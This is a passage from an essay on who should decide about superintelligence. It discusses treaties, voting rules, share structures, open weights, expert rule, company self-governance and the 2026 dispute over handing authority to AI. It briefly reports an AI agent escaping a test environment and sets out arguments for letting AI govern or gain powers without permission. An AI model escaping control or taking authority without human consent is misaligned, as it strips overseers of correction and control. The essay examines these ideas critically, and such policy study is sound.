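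One compromise is to require both a majority of countries and a majority of people. The Council of the European Union passes most laws if 55% of member states agree and they contain 65% of the population. None of the three coalitions in the table would meet that test. B, C, D and E together would, but if they forbade the model, A could leave with 60% of the money and train it alone. Any voting rule that the leading country dislikes therefore needs to come with a reason for that country to stay, such as access to its allies' chips.

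### A ban until the public agrees

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" rather than supervision of it. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in". The statement lists 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complained that companies were going ahead without "broad public consent".

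The statement would ban building superintelligence until both scientists and the public agreed to it, which reverses the burden of proof in OpenAI's plan. Public demand for benefits such as new medicines would not be enough to lift the ban without scientists' agreement.

But the statement includes no procedure for establishing either condition. Public buy-in could mean favourable polls, parliamentary votes like those that ratify treaties, referendums, or approval by a global citizens' assembly, and these could easily produce different results.

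Someone would also have to decide whether to count public consent worldwide, by country or by region. A simple worldwide majority could outvote all of Africa, which has less than a fifth of the world's population. If every country had to agree, Iceland's 400,000 people could block a decision affecting eight billion. Requiring a majority in each large region would avoid both extremes.

The required majority should probably be well above half, because the public can reverse a mistaken refusal by voting again the next year but may never be able to take back a mistaken approval. Refusal can also do harm, since people may die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured. That is a reason to repeat the vote regularly, but not to lower the threshold. A referendum that followed several citizens' assemblies on the same question would be the most convincing evidence of public consent, though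 it would take years to organise.

Existing polls fall far short of this. In the organisers' own 2025 poll, quoted by a commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* takes the 64% as agreement with the statement. That goes a little too far, because people who want proof of safety do not necessarily want a public veto. Many of the 64% might be content to go ahead once scientists were satisfied.

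In the five more recent American polls that Hendrix compared, majorities said only that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These results are good evidence that the public has not bought in so far. They don't show how many people would support a permanent ban, and they cover only the United States.

The desire for limits on AI crosses party lines. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as both the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. An organisation can endorse a declaration without a vote by its members, but a coalition this broad would make it harder for either American party to dismiss a ban as the other side's idea.

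Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot (Miotti, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). A ban needs less public consent than permission to build superintelligence does, because a ban keeps people's options open and a later vote can lift it.

### What the UN's first Dialogue could decide

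The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to every member state and to companies, charities and researchers. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

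The Dialogue has no power to ban, license or inspect anything. The UN General Assembly resolution that created it, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), describes it as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. It meets for at most two days a year, and its two co-chairs write a summary. The resolution excludes military uses of AI, so the Dialogue does not cover much of what governments fear from a rival's superintelligence.

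The same resolution set up the scientific panel, whose 40 members publish a yearly report that must be "non-prescriptive". The panel could help show whether scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, which is the statement's first condition, but it could not recommend imposing or lifting a ban.

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI has great promise as well as risks; countries differ widely in their ability to develop and govern it; human rights matter throughout, especially the protection of children; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of these areas covers whether anyone should build superintelligence.

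Countries disagree even about human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be based on human rights law. Access to the technology seemed the theme most likely to produce commitments.

The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The General Assembly may then decide whether to continue the Dialogue. The Dialogue would be a reasonable place to debate what public buy-in means, but it cannot authorise or forbid superintelligence.

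The UN Security Council can bind every member state with its decisions. In September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France wanted countries to write common rules within the UN, but the American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). A year earlier he had told the council that the United States totally rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The United States can veto the council's resolutions, so the council will not create an inspection agency while this remains American policy.

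### Whom governments speak for

An international body counts the votes of governments, and governments don't always want what their people want. Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments ranked building countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups ranked safety first. People who write to the UN are not a representative sample of the public, so this is only weak evidence that governments and the public disagree. But the way votes are counted can produce a gap between them even when every government is elected. In the example above, D and E together win a vote weighted by population. If just over half of their people want the new model and nobody elsewhere does, it goes ahead with the support of about a third of the total population.

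Direct public participation can narrow this gap. The Citizens' Track would bring evidence from community assemblies into the negotiations, and a treaty could require a referendum before it permitted superintelligence. Some governments would resist even the Citizens' Track, the milder of the two. Russia told the Security Council that states should settle controls on AI at the national level and that any dialogue should be between governments, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for China's state news agency (Shang and Tan, 2026).

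Authoritarian states raise a harder problem, because if their governments vote on whether to build superintelligence, people who cannot remove their rulers would be counted as having consented to it. The Trump administration complained in its AI Action Plan that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over international bodies that deal with AI (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*).

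An international body could admit every state to a ban on superintelligence, but count a country as having consented to building it only after a free vote of its people, or the best available substitute. A dictatorship's promise not to build superintelligence is useful to everyone if inspectors can check it, and arms control treaties have long worked this way. But a dictatorship's vote in favour of building is no evidence that its people agree. Under this rule, a government that forbade free votes could block permission indefinitely. That is a serious drawback if superintelligence turns out to be safe, and the members would probably need some way round it, such as independent surveys.

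Leaving China out would not solve the problem. Forethought expects a small group of allies to reach agreement faster, but it acknowledges that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. A body without China would also leave about a sixth of humanity unrepresented.

### Checking that countries comply

Inspectors would have some advantages. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is in two countries. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so an agency could track those chips from the factory to the data centre.

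AI is still harder to inspect than nuclear material. Uranium enriched to 90% has few peaceful uses, while the same chips can run a hospital's software one day and train a dangerous model the next. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing, and companies and armies would object to showing them. A developer could also split its training across several sites. As methods improve, the same capability needs less computing power, so the agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting more places. Even nuclear inspectors have missed a great deal. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was regularly inspecting its declared sites.

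Ryan Nabil doubts that a single agency could handle the variety of problems AI raises, and would rather update the UN's existing institutions (Nabil, *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*). This is a good argument against an agency for AI in general, but a weaker one against the agency OpenAI proposes, which would cover only the most powerful systems and the gravest risks.

Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries first make narrow agreements everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and build systems for evaluating and verifying frontier AI (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the United States and China have already made a narrow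 deal on AI incidents, though they disagree about almost everything else in AI governance.

Such steps would give inspectors practice before anyone relied on them to enforce a ban or a limit on the pace of development. A ban would probably be easier to check, because inspectors would only have to establish that a forbidden training run was under way. To check a limit on pace, they would also have to measure how much more capable the new model was than the last.

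## Ownership of and access to AI should be spread widely

Some proposals would spread ownership of powerful AI, or access to it, among many people, whereas inspectors, legislatures and citizens' assemblies try to restrain whoever controls it. Their supporters think people share power when many of them own the companies that build AI, or can run the AI themselves, whatever voting procedure their country uses. A government can ignore an assembly's report or withdraw from a treaty. People who own shares or have a working copy of a model depend less on the government keeping its commitments, at least while the law protects property.

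### Bostrom's Open Global Investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, tentatively favours letting companies develop AGI while people and governments all over the world buy shares in them. The model has five elements:

1. Wide international shareholding. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments can all invest, including governments the host country regards as rivals. There might be a high limit for any single country, such as 20%.
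2. Protection against expropriation. The host government promises not to nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell.
3. Stronger corporate governance. For example, the board meets more often than usual and has more resources for internal oversight.
4. A government framework for responsible AI. The host government can block an unsafe product, or stop work on more advanced models until the company meets safety standards.
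5. International agreements, as far as they are desirable and feasible.

The second element is the hardest to guarantee, so Bostrom suggests putting data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments a way to switch them off. For example, nine countries could hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would run only while at least four of them kept sending signed messages. At least six countries would then have to stay silent to stop the company.

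The model has two versions, and Bostrom does not choose between them. In the single-company version, the host government helps one company get far ahead, perhaps by licensing no one else, restricting competitors' chips and letting the company buy its competitors. A company with a long lead could pause to test its safeguards without losing the race. The many-company version is closer to the present industry. Competition keeps any one company from dominating, but if a company holds back a harmful product, a rival may sell it instead. The single-company version concentrates power in one organization, as a single world laboratory would.

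### Why Bostrom prefers companies when time is short

Bostrom compares the model with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project and with international projects like CERN and Intelsat. The model relies on company law and stock markets, which already exist, while a treaty could take years or decades. The people who now run and finance AI companies would resist new shareholders less than a state takeover. Governments would not have to fund the company, and it would not have to keep secrets among staff from nearly 200 countries.

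Investment might also reduce international rivalry a little. If Chinese investors owned part of an American company, they would gain from its success and have some say in what it did. Bostrom admits that this is not enough at present to make rivals give up their own projects. He also grants that other countries might find an Intelsat-style body more dignified and would probably pay less tax to the United States under one.

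The fairness comparison uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). If every American had an equal stake in a national project and no one else had any, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership, so open investment would be slightly less unequal.

That is a narrow win, and it depends on equating a financial stake with influence, which is accurate only if every share carries the same vote. Buying shares doesn't redistribute much wealth either. New investors pay a market price that already reflects what others expect from AI, so they make unusual gains only if the company exceeds those expectations. People with no savings get nothing directly. Bostrom replies that they would have even less influence over a private company or a national project. Governments,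 charities and religious organisations could also buy shares on their behalf and decide democratically how to vote.

The case for relying on shareholders, like the case for treaties, is weaker if time is short. Bostrom expects that if AI improves very fast, regulation will not keep up, and much will depend on the judgement of the few people in key positions. Shareholders usually vote once a year, so they could choose some of those people beforehand but would have little part in a decision made within a week.

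### What critics say, and Bostrom's replies

Critics doubt that governments would respect foreign investors' property. China limits foreign investment and has considerable control over its companies, and even the United States may be unable to promise credibly that it would respect foreign holdings. Bostrom answers that this affects how likely the model is, not how desirable, and that foreigners still buy American government bonds in large quantities. But a government has much less to gain by cheating its bondholders than by seizing a company on the verge of superintelligence, and after such a seizure it would have less to fear from retaliation. The Trump administration's 2026 restrictions on frontier models show that a government can also take over important decisions without taking investors' shares.

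Another complaint is that the model would change too little. Bostrom agrees that the situation in 2025 already roughly resembled the model, and thinks it is useful partly as a reason to resist nationalisation. Under the model, governments can add whatever safety rules they like. He intends it for the period before full superintelligence, after which people may need quite different institutions. A lasting pause would need a separate proposal.

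The model could make strict rules harder to pass. It protects the company by giving politicians and other influential people a financial reason to oppose expropriation, but they would also have a financial reason to oppose a safety rule that lowered the share price. Investors who own a little of every AI company have less reason to want one of them to win the race, but they still profit if the whole industry grows quickly.

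The third criticism is that founders and early investors would make enormous gains they may not deserve. Some critics believe that these people increased the risk of human extinction by building AI companies at all. Bostrom replies that they worked and invested under the existing rules, so society should be reluctant to confiscate the proceeds later, and that moral praise and blame may be a better response. He would accept higher taxes on the largest fortunes, such as an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion, provided the rates stayed well short of 100%. His reply is reasonable for past conduct but less convincing for future conduct, because legislators could make companies pay for dangers they create from now on without changing any rule retrospectively.

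### How a tenth of the shares can outvote the rest

A share usually combines a claim on profits with a vote, but a company can separate them. Suppose it has 100 shares, of which ten carry ten votes each and the other 90 carry one each. Those ten shares carry 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, so the owners of a tenth of the company can outvote everyone else.

With ten votes per special share, just over 9% of the shares is enough for a majority. With 1,000 votes per share, about 0.1% is enough. Bostrom uses these numbers of votes in an illustration with three classes of share. Anyone in the world could buy Class A, Class B might be only for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and Class C could go to founders and other key parties. If Class B made up 10% of the company and Class C only 0.1%, the votes would divide like this:

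| Class | Votes per share | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 89.9% | 31.0% |
| B | 10 | 10.0% | 34.5% |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1% | 34.5% |

The general public would own nearly all of this company but would be outvoted whenever the other two classes of shareholders agreed. Bostrom says that ideally both profits and votes should be widely distributed, but the model does not require it.

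### What the public bought from Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with five classes of common stock, only one of them on sale to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, pointed out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out their rights:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
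|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders, with a single share | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

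Investors in Anthropic's public offering bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). They received about 6% of the company by one count of its total shares and about 8% by another. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) put it at $1.3 trillion at a closing price of $97, which implies about 13.4 billion shares. The larger total probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

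Unissued shares cannot vote, so the smaller total better measures voting power. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, all of it Class N. That leaves at most 72% of the shares, or about 9.6 billion, in Class A. The shares sold to the public are about 12% of those, so they carry about 12% of 49.9%, or about 6%, of the general vote. With the larger total, the result would be about 4%.

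The public has even less influence than the 6% figure implies. The general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they can win any of the three seats even if every other shareholder opposes them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run most of the company indefinitely, and notes that they can overrule the trust with the employees' support.

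Large investors are in a similar position. Amazon's stock was worth well over $100 billion at the offer price, but in an ordinary shareholder vote it counts for less than a single Class A share. Amazon and Google may still have influence as suppliers. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over financing, deliveries and unpaid rent.

There may be good reasons for this structure, since it lets the founders refuse shareholders who might press Anthropic to release a model too early for quick profits. But the flotation spread the company's profits and risks much more widely than it spread control. An investor who wants Anthropic to slow down can sell the shares or complain, and people without shares can also complain.

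### A public wealth fund

Most people will never buy shares in an AI company. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, which would give citizens a share of the income from AI without requiring them to invest. The fund would not give them any control over AI companies.

The income would be modest at first. If an American fund held 10% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, its stake would be worth about $440 for each person in the country. Paying out 4% of that each year would give each person about $18. The payments would matter far more if AI companies came to earn much of the world's income while wages fell.

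If people lived on payments instead of wages, they would depend heavily on whoever set the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Alaskans could still live on their wages that year and vote in the next election. People with no wages would be in a weaker position, and their government might need their cooperation less.

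A fund could give citizens some control if it bought voting shares and let them decide how to vote, for instance through an assembly chosen by lot. It would have to invest in companies where it could win a shareholder vote. At Anthropic, the founders would outvote the fund even if it owned every Class A share.

### A capable AI for everyone

Wide access lets people use AI themselves. A company can give everyone an AI assistant, or it can publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run their own copy of the model. The company cannot withdraw that copy, quietly change it or cut off a user it dislikes, as it can with an assistant that runs on its own machines.

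The obvious difficulty is that someone has to build superintelligence first and then choose to give it away. Dickens sketches a gradual way round this:

1. Give everyone a personal AI that is smart but not superintelligent.
2. Improve the next model only slightly, so that it could not defeat all the existing ones together.
3. Give everyone the new model, and repeat.

If the leading company kept a new model for itself, it would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it could not win. Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of avoiding the problem.

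The size of a safe step depends on chips as well as on the model. Suppose that a group's strength is the capability of its AI multiplied by the number of chips it has. A company with 20% of the world's chips would need a model four times as capable as everyone else's to match their combined strength. A company with half the chips would be ahead after any improvement. The others would also have to act together, which billions of people with personal assistants might find difficult.

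The main objection to wide access is that it spreads dangerous capability. If one person in ten million wanted to kill as many people as possible, a world of eight billion would contain 800 such people, each with a highly capable assistant. Everyone else's assistants could help with defence, but that may not be enough if attacking is easier than defending. For example, a new disease might spread faster than anyone could make and distribute a vaccine. Dickens doubts that the gradual plan helps with this. He also warns that many superintelligences with different goals could threaten or fight one another.

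Companies can reduce the danger by keeping the weights secret and making the assistant refuse harmful requests. But then those companies decide what everyone's AI will do, and people lose much of the independence that access was supposed to give them. The case for publishing a model's weights is stronger when the model is less dangerous, so open weights probably suit today's ordinary models better than superintelligence.

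Wide access also doesn't remove the need for international rules. To keep each step small, countries would have to agree on limits, monitor chips, forbid recursive self-improvement and be able to shut down the data centres of anyone who breaks the rules. Dickens would prefer a treaty that pauses the development of dangerous AI, which needs much the same enforcement and carries less risk.

### Governing AI as a commons

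Publishing weights lets everyone use a model without giving anyone a say in how people use it. A commons has members and rules. The economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local people had managed together, some of them for centuries, and identified eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share. In June 2026 Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applied them to five resources: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. A supercomputer that several universities shared might follow the principles like this:

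| Ostrom's principle | Rule for the supercomputer |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list states who the members are and which machines they share |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Members' computing time reflects what they contribute |
| Collective choice | The people who use the machine can change its rules |
| Monitoring | Auditors who answer to the members check what runs on it |
| Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a warning, and repeated ones bring a loss of access |
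| Conflict resolution | A panel settles disputes quickly and cheaply |
| Right to organise | The government accepts the group's authority to run itself |
| Nested organisation | Local groups manage their own affairs within a larger network |

Garrido-Merchán regards collective choice as the clearest difference from a company, where owners make the rules, and from regulation, where a statute does.

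The BigScience workshop put some of this into practice. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, brought together over 1,000 researchers, who trained a language model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and released it in 2022. They divided the work among themselves, chose the data and wrote a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. Monitoring and sanctions were much weaker, because anyone who downloads the model can break the licence in private.

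Computing power is a serious limit on a commons. Training BLOOM took about 4% of the 10²⁵ operations at which Anthropic's proposed federal law would start to apply. To train a frontier model, a commons would need a government or a company to lend it far more chips, and the lender could take them back. Clear boundaries would also be hard to draw around superintelligence, since its effects would reach billions of people outside any group of members.

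Evaluation is more promising because it needs far less computing power. Universities, unions and consumer groups could jointly maintain the tests for dangerous capabilities, which would help with Khan's worry that AI companies will shape the benchmarks. They would need a law that gives them access to unreleased models and attaches consequences to a failed test.

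## Experts, companies or the AI itself should decide

Citizens' assemblies, elections and share ownership would give some influence over superintelligence to people who know very little about it. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people are owed competent decisions, whoever makes them. Others would leave these decisions to a secret government project, the companies that build AI, or the AI itself.

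### Brennan's case for rule by the knowledgeable

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Brennan asks readers to imagine a murder trial in which the jurors ignore the evidence, fail to understand it, or convict because they dislike the defendant. Most people would agree that the state should not act on that verdict, even if it happens to be correct. Brennan generalizes this into the competence principle, under which nobody may take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, by deciding incompetently or in bad faith. Voters make such decisions for whole countries, but most know little about policy and have little reason to learn, because a single vote almost never changes the result. Brennan concludes that if epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, worked better than democracy, people would be entitled to it.

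The argument seems to apply strongly to superintelligence, because the stakes are higher than in any trial and few voters could explain how companies train a model.

Brennan suggests several forms of epistocracy. One is a council of people who have passed a demanding exam and can veto laws but not make them. In another, enlightened preference voting, everyone votes, takes a quiz on basic facts, and gives details such as age and income. Statisticians then estimate how each group would have voted if all its members had got full marks, and the estimate decides the matter. Suppose a country votes this way on a cap on the size of training runs:

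| Group | Share of voters | Support among all voters | Support among those with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Country | 40% | 50% | 55% |

The cap fails on the votes people actually cast, with 44% in favour, but passes on the estimate, with 58%.

This method assumes that the high scorers differ from the rest of their group only in knowledge. If they are also more likely to own shares in AI companies, the estimate will partly reflect their financial interests. Someone also has to write the quiz, and AI companies know many of the facts worth asking about.

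The competence principle is more useful for ruling out decision-makers than for choosing them. It counts equally against voters who ban a technology in a panic and a company that releases a model before testing is finished.

David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better doesn't give anyone the right to rule, even if the experts are always right. He thinks political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and they will not all accept the same list of experts. Educated people may also share biases that nobody has noticed. Many of the people who understand frontier AI models best have fortunes that depend on them, which is an obvious source of bias.

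Hélène Landemore doubts that a small group of experts would make better decisions. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large, varied group can outperform a smaller, cleverer one because its members make different mistakes. Suppose the true chance that a model will escape its developer's control is 30%. Three engineers with similar training estimate 10%, 12% and 14%. Their average error is 18 points, and their combined estimate of 12% is also 18 points too low. An engineer, a prison governor and an insurer estimate 5%, 25% and 65%. Their average error is larger, at about 22 points, but their combined estimate is about 32%. The advantage disappears if everyone errs in the same direction, which might happen if they all learned about AI from the same films.

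Rost points out that Landemore compares people with other people, so her argument may not apply to a machine whose abilities are different in kind from ours. Estlund's argument still applies to such a machine because it doesn't depend on who is cleverer.

### A secret national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The original project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and tested a bomb just under three years after it began.

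The case for a government-run AI project rests on security and speed. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the results of years of expensive work for free, and a government could guard the weights as it guards nuclear secrets. It could also end the race between the leading companies by merging them, as a joint laboratory would. One official could order a halt in minutes. The president in charge would also have been elected, unlike the heads of AI companies.

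But the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Americans better than from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed bomb designs to Moscow, while Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the work until he became president in April 1945. That July, 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition asking him not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused published terms of surrender, but the petition did not reach him before he used the bomb.

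Voters cannot hold a president to account for decisions they don't know about. A modern project could probably hide its decisions but not its existence, because its data centres would use as much electricity as a city. Rivals would therefore know enough to fear it, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such a project could lead to sabotage or war. If the project succeeded, the government would also depend less on soldiers and officials, who can now refuse to carry out illegal orders. In the CBS interview that Lovely quotes, Amodei worried that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company.

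### Companies that govern themselves

AI companies already have the specialists and the models, and they can stop their own work without waiting for a law. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. Anthropic is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, which is long enough for extra tests but not for serious public consultation.

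Some supporters of company control want the more careful companies to stay ahead. The essayist Scott Alexander defends a "plan C", in which these companies build dangerous AI as early as they can, work on its safety, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is functionally the same as the nationalist case for racing. Supporters of both argue that powerful AI is dangerous and that "we are the good guys", so we should build it first. Any competitor can claim to be the good guys, so outsiders need a way to check who is right.

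Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission:

| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | The sitting trustees | The foundation's sitting directors |
| Company directors it appoints | Four of seven | All of them |
| Company directors it can remove | Those it elected | Any of them |
| Financial stake in the company | None for the trustees | About 26% when the present structure began in October 2025 |

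The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop OpenAI from releasing a model. At first the foundation's board and the company's board had nearly the same members, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. Delaware's attorney general required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

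OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 suggests that legal powers like these may not be enough. No shareholder could overrule the old board when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid". But Microsoft, which had no vote, offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and the employees' threat to leave helped bring him back. Many of them expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, so they had a financial motive as well as loyalty.

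OpenAI's foundation has much the same legal power as the old board, and the same weakness if staff and suppliers side with the chief executive. Anthropic's trust is probably weaker, because the co-founders can overrule it if employees vote with them, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their way. The employees' vote would be a useful check on foolish trustees, but many employees own shares that could lose value if the trust delayed a model. Nobody outside either company can vote out the foundation's board or the trustees.

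On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the statement does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The statement leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which is a significant concession to the democratic case, but society would need a procedure for making that decision.

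James O'Sullivan, who studies technology and culture, is suspicious of such warnings. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), he argues that AI's builders present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians by predicting catastrophe, and that this role requires huge investment and little regulation. That may explain why companies prefer some safety rules to others, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. A company that delays its own model also gives up potential revenue to act on its warning.

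### The November 2026 dispute about handing over decisions

The Axios report of 25 November 2026, which Amodei rejected, was about people who would give authority to AI itself. Mills (2026) wrote in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once statistics show a self-driving car is safer than a human driver, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths. By the same reasoning, if AI also became better at curing diseases and preventing disasters, keeping people in charge of that work could lead to far more deaths.

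Amodei said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, and Altman both spoke against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that Axios had confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He supports many uses of the second kind. He wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*), which is close to Estlund's position. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products,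 and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

One way to draw Amodei's distinction is to ask whether the AI carries out an aim that someone gave it or sets aims that other people must live with:

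| Field | AI completes a task | AI governs |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Drives a passenger to an address | Decides who may drive in the city |
| Medicine | Designs a cancer drug | Decides which patients receive it |
| Economy | Prepares a company's accounts | Decides how much each person gets |
| AI research | Runs an experiment for a scientist | Decides what the next model will value |

By this test, most of the remarks Axios collected are about tasks. The clearest exception comes from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think people should be rewarded for. He presented this only as a possibility and added that human values could guide the distribution.

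An AI assigned only tasks can also end up governing without anyone deciding that it should. An official who approves every recommendation because the AI has always been right is no longer really deciding. Rost describes how an AI's formal powers could grow as well, if legislatures delegated one more subject each time it did well, or approved after a crisis what it had done without permission.

Some people openly defend handing control to AI. Alexander writes that if people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI shared their values, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity." Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes this and asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and where most of humanity would get to consent. Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, according to Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei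 disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, though this may include people who expect a handover without supporting it. Dean Ball of OpenAI said in a lecture that many in the industry accept AI control because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, knows of only one alternative to a handover that is no worse, which is not to build superintelligence. If so, the decision to build may settle who governs afterwards, which strengthens the case for putting that decision to the public.

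### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI safety, proposed in 2004 that an AI could act on humanity's wishes without adding its makers' own. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that hands him box A does what he asked, while one that hands him box B gives him what he wants. Yudkowsky called the same idea, applied to everyone, coherent extrapolated volition. It has roughly three steps:

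1. The AI works out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish to be.
2. It looks for wishes on which these improved versions of people agree.
3. It acts where the agreement is strong and the prediction is reliable, and otherwise leaves people alone. Stopping something people would regret requires less agreement than steering them towards a particular future.

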